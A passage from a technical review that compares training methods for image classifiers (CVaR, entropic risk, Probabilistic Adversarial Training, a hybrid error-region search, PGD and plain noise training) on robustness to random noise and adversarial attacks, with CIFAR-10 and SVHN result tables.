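| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CVaR | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 94.4 | 94.3 | 89.4 | 2.7 |
| SVHN, noise | 94.7 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 2.1 |
| SVHN, PGD | 91.2 | 91.3 | 83.8 | 44.9 |
| SVHN, CVaR | 95.0 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 3.1 |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR training lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points and raises the share of images classified correctly on 99% of their perturbed copies by more than nine points. It gives no protection against attacks. On handwritten digits, with noise of up to 0.3, it reaches 98.5% on the strict measure, compared with 98.3% for PGD training. Under attack, it reaches only 26%, compared with 94% for PGD training.

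The CIFAR-10 result for plain noise training looks too low because it is no better than ordinary training. With about the same noise, Wang and colleagues found that noise training raised accuracy on noisy images from 89.4% to 92.4%. In PRBench, a noise-trained ResNet-18 reached 89.4% on the strict measure, slightly above the 88.6% for CVaR here. Training on one random perturbation per image may therefore provide much of the benefit that appears to come from CVaR.

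### Exponential weights

CVaR gives equal weight to all losses above its threshold and ignores the rest. Entropic value-at-risk uses every loss, with weights that grow exponentially with the loss:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho=\min_{z>0}\;\frac1z\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta\,e^{z\ell}}{\rho}.$$

The entropic value-at-risk is never smaller than CVaR. For the ten losses at $\rho=0.2$, it is about 2.48, between the CVaR of 2.00 and the maximum of 2.80. *PRASS* (2024) trains networks to minimise it, estimating it by sampling random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues consider this method so similar to CVaR training that PRBench groups the two and reports no separate accuracy or training time for PRASS.

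Fixing $z$ and leaving out $\rho$ gives a simpler loss, the entropic risk $\frac1z\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{z\ell}$. As $z$ increases, it moves from the average loss towards the maximum loss. Robey and colleagues object that $z$ has no direct interpretation as a tolerance and that large values make the gradient unstable. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, this loss gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 90.0% noisy accuracy, both lower than with ordinary training, and 8.9% accuracy under attack.

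### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim to sample perturbations that are likely to cause errors. They start from a Gaussian distribution around the image and give more weight to perturbed images $x'$ with a high loss:

$$p(x')\propto\exp\big(-c_1\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c_2\,\ell(F(x'),y)\big).$$

To draw a sample, the program starts from a random image and takes 100 steps of Langevin dynamics. Each step adds a little noise, then follows the gradient towards images that are closer to the original and have a higher loss. The network trains on one sample per image, with slightly less weight on samples with high losses.

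The method comes from a lower bound on the share of Gaussian perturbations that the classifier gets right. The bound contains a KL divergence, but expanding it leaves the average loss under Gaussian noise as the only part that depends on the network, so improving the bound is the same as noise training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that with the exact weights $e^{-c_2\ell}$ and many samples per image, the gradient approaches the noise-training gradient, because the weights cancel the sampling's bias toward high losses.

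In practice, with one sample per image, they replace $c_2=0.42$ in the weights with 0.001, because the larger value would nearly eliminate difficult images from training. A loss of 5 then gets only 0.5% less weight than a loss of 0.1. They show that with exact sampling, this version minimises the entropic risk with $z\approx0.42$, apart from a slight reweighting of the images. For the ten losses, this risk is 0.69, still fairly close to the average of 0.50.

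However, the published settings do not sample from the intended distribution. With a step size of 0.3, Langevin dynamics requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$ at each step, but the experiments use 0.001. With so little noise, the steps are essentially an attack with a penalty on squared distance. Without the limits on pixel values and gradients, the steps would settle where the perturbation is 0.7 times the gradient of the loss.

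The results also resemble those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 82.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training and 82.0% after PGD training. The published noise scores apparently cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the table shows them multiplied by clean accuracy. Clean logit pairing is a form of adversarial training that penalises squared differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

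| Training | Clean | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 82.0 | 78.1 | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 44.1 |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.4 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 32.5 |

The new method performs best under the strongest noise, but under attack it is much weaker than the other two adversarial methods. It takes about seven minutes per pass through the data on a single graphics processor, or nearly 12 hours for 100 passes. The comparison doesn't include noise training, although according to the theory that is the ideal version of the method.

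Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute part of the gain to the weights. With a wider network on CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowered the published score at noise 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0%, but with ResNet-18 the score was 59.8% with or without them. Because the weights are almost equal, they are unlikely to have caused the three-point difference. Variation between training runs is a more plausible explanation.

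### Searching for regions made up of errors

Zhao proposes a hybrid that uses attacks to improve robustness to random noise. Instead of the perturbation with the highest loss, it looks for the centre of the largest ball that contains nothing but errors:

$$\max_{\delta,\,k}\;k\quad\text{such that every input within } k \text{ of } x+\delta \text{ is an error, and } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma.$$

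Here $\gamma$ is the limit on the perturbation. The network then trains on $x+\delta$, in the hope that correcting the centre also corrects the errors around it. An exact search is not feasible, so the implementation in PRBench runs PGD from several starting points, explores the area around each error it finds, and chooses the error with the largest surrounding region of errors.

A wide ball of errors may contain only a small fraction of the possible perturbations. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of the full perturbation set has $2^{-3072}$ of the set's volume. Training at the ball's centre might also correct errors outside the ball, and any benefit must therefore come from those corrections.

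PRBench gives results for the hybrid and for CVaR training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. In the table, KL-PGD is PRBench's improved adversarial training, which borrows its search from TRADES. The noise is uniform, and the noise columns again include the clean errors:

| Training | Clean | Noise 0.03 | Right on 99% of copies at 0.03 | Noise 0.12 | Under AutoAttack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
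| Noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 61.4 | 0.0 | 61 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 86.1 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 160 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 79.5 | 46.3 | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 44.8 | 27 |

CVaR training does worse than plain noise training on clean and noisy images and takes 20 times as long. Its accuracy is 41.8% under a 10-step PGD attack but zero under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure is misleading. The hybrid improves on PGD training except under attack, but KL-PGD beats the hybrid in every column and takes about a sixth of the time.

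### Is adversarial training enough?

These results support part of the objection in PRBench that methods designed for random noise are unnecessary because adversarial training already handles it. They give little reason to use CVaR or the hybrid, but they do not show that adversarial training can replace plain noise training, which is better on clean images and under mild noise.

Under strong noise, a fair comparison also has to match the training noise to the test noise. Wang and colleagues did this with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaging over five runs. The table converts their noise limits to the scale on which pixel values run from 0 to 1:

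| Training | Clean | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.10 | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise up to 0.03 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
| Noise up to 0.10 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD up to 0.03 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

At both noise levels, the network trained on matching noise is about four points more accurate than the PGD-trained one, and PGD training took about six times as long. However, training on the stronger noise lowers clean accuracy by five points, as much as PGD training does. Noise training is therefore better on clean images only if mild training noise is enough. Someone who expects strong noise loses similar clean accuracy with either method and has to choose between four more points of accuracy under noise and protection from attacks.

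Noise training also generalises better. The two noise-trained networks lose 5.7 points of accuracy between training and test images under matching noise, while the PGD-trained network loses 8.2 points under the weaker noise and 8.8 under the stronger. Under attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy falls 27 points, from 67.3% on training images to 40.1% on test images, but this gap matters only when defending against attacks.

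Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. For both noise training and ordinary training, they prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss that grows only logarithmically with the size of the widest layer. For adversarial training, they cite a result that the complexity of the set of possible losses grows at least as fast as the square root of the input dimension, which makes a large gap possible but does not prove that one occurs.

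Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the stability of training. Their bound on the generalization gap for adversarial training contains a term that does not shrink as the number of examples grows, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the network's weights change. They say that CVaR avoids this term because it is smooth whenever the underlying loss is smooth, but this is not true in general. With two equally likely perturbations and $\rho=\tfrac12$, CVaR is the larger of the two losses, and its gradient can jump when the other loss becomes larger. The argument does hold for plain noise training, because an average of smooth losses is always smooth.
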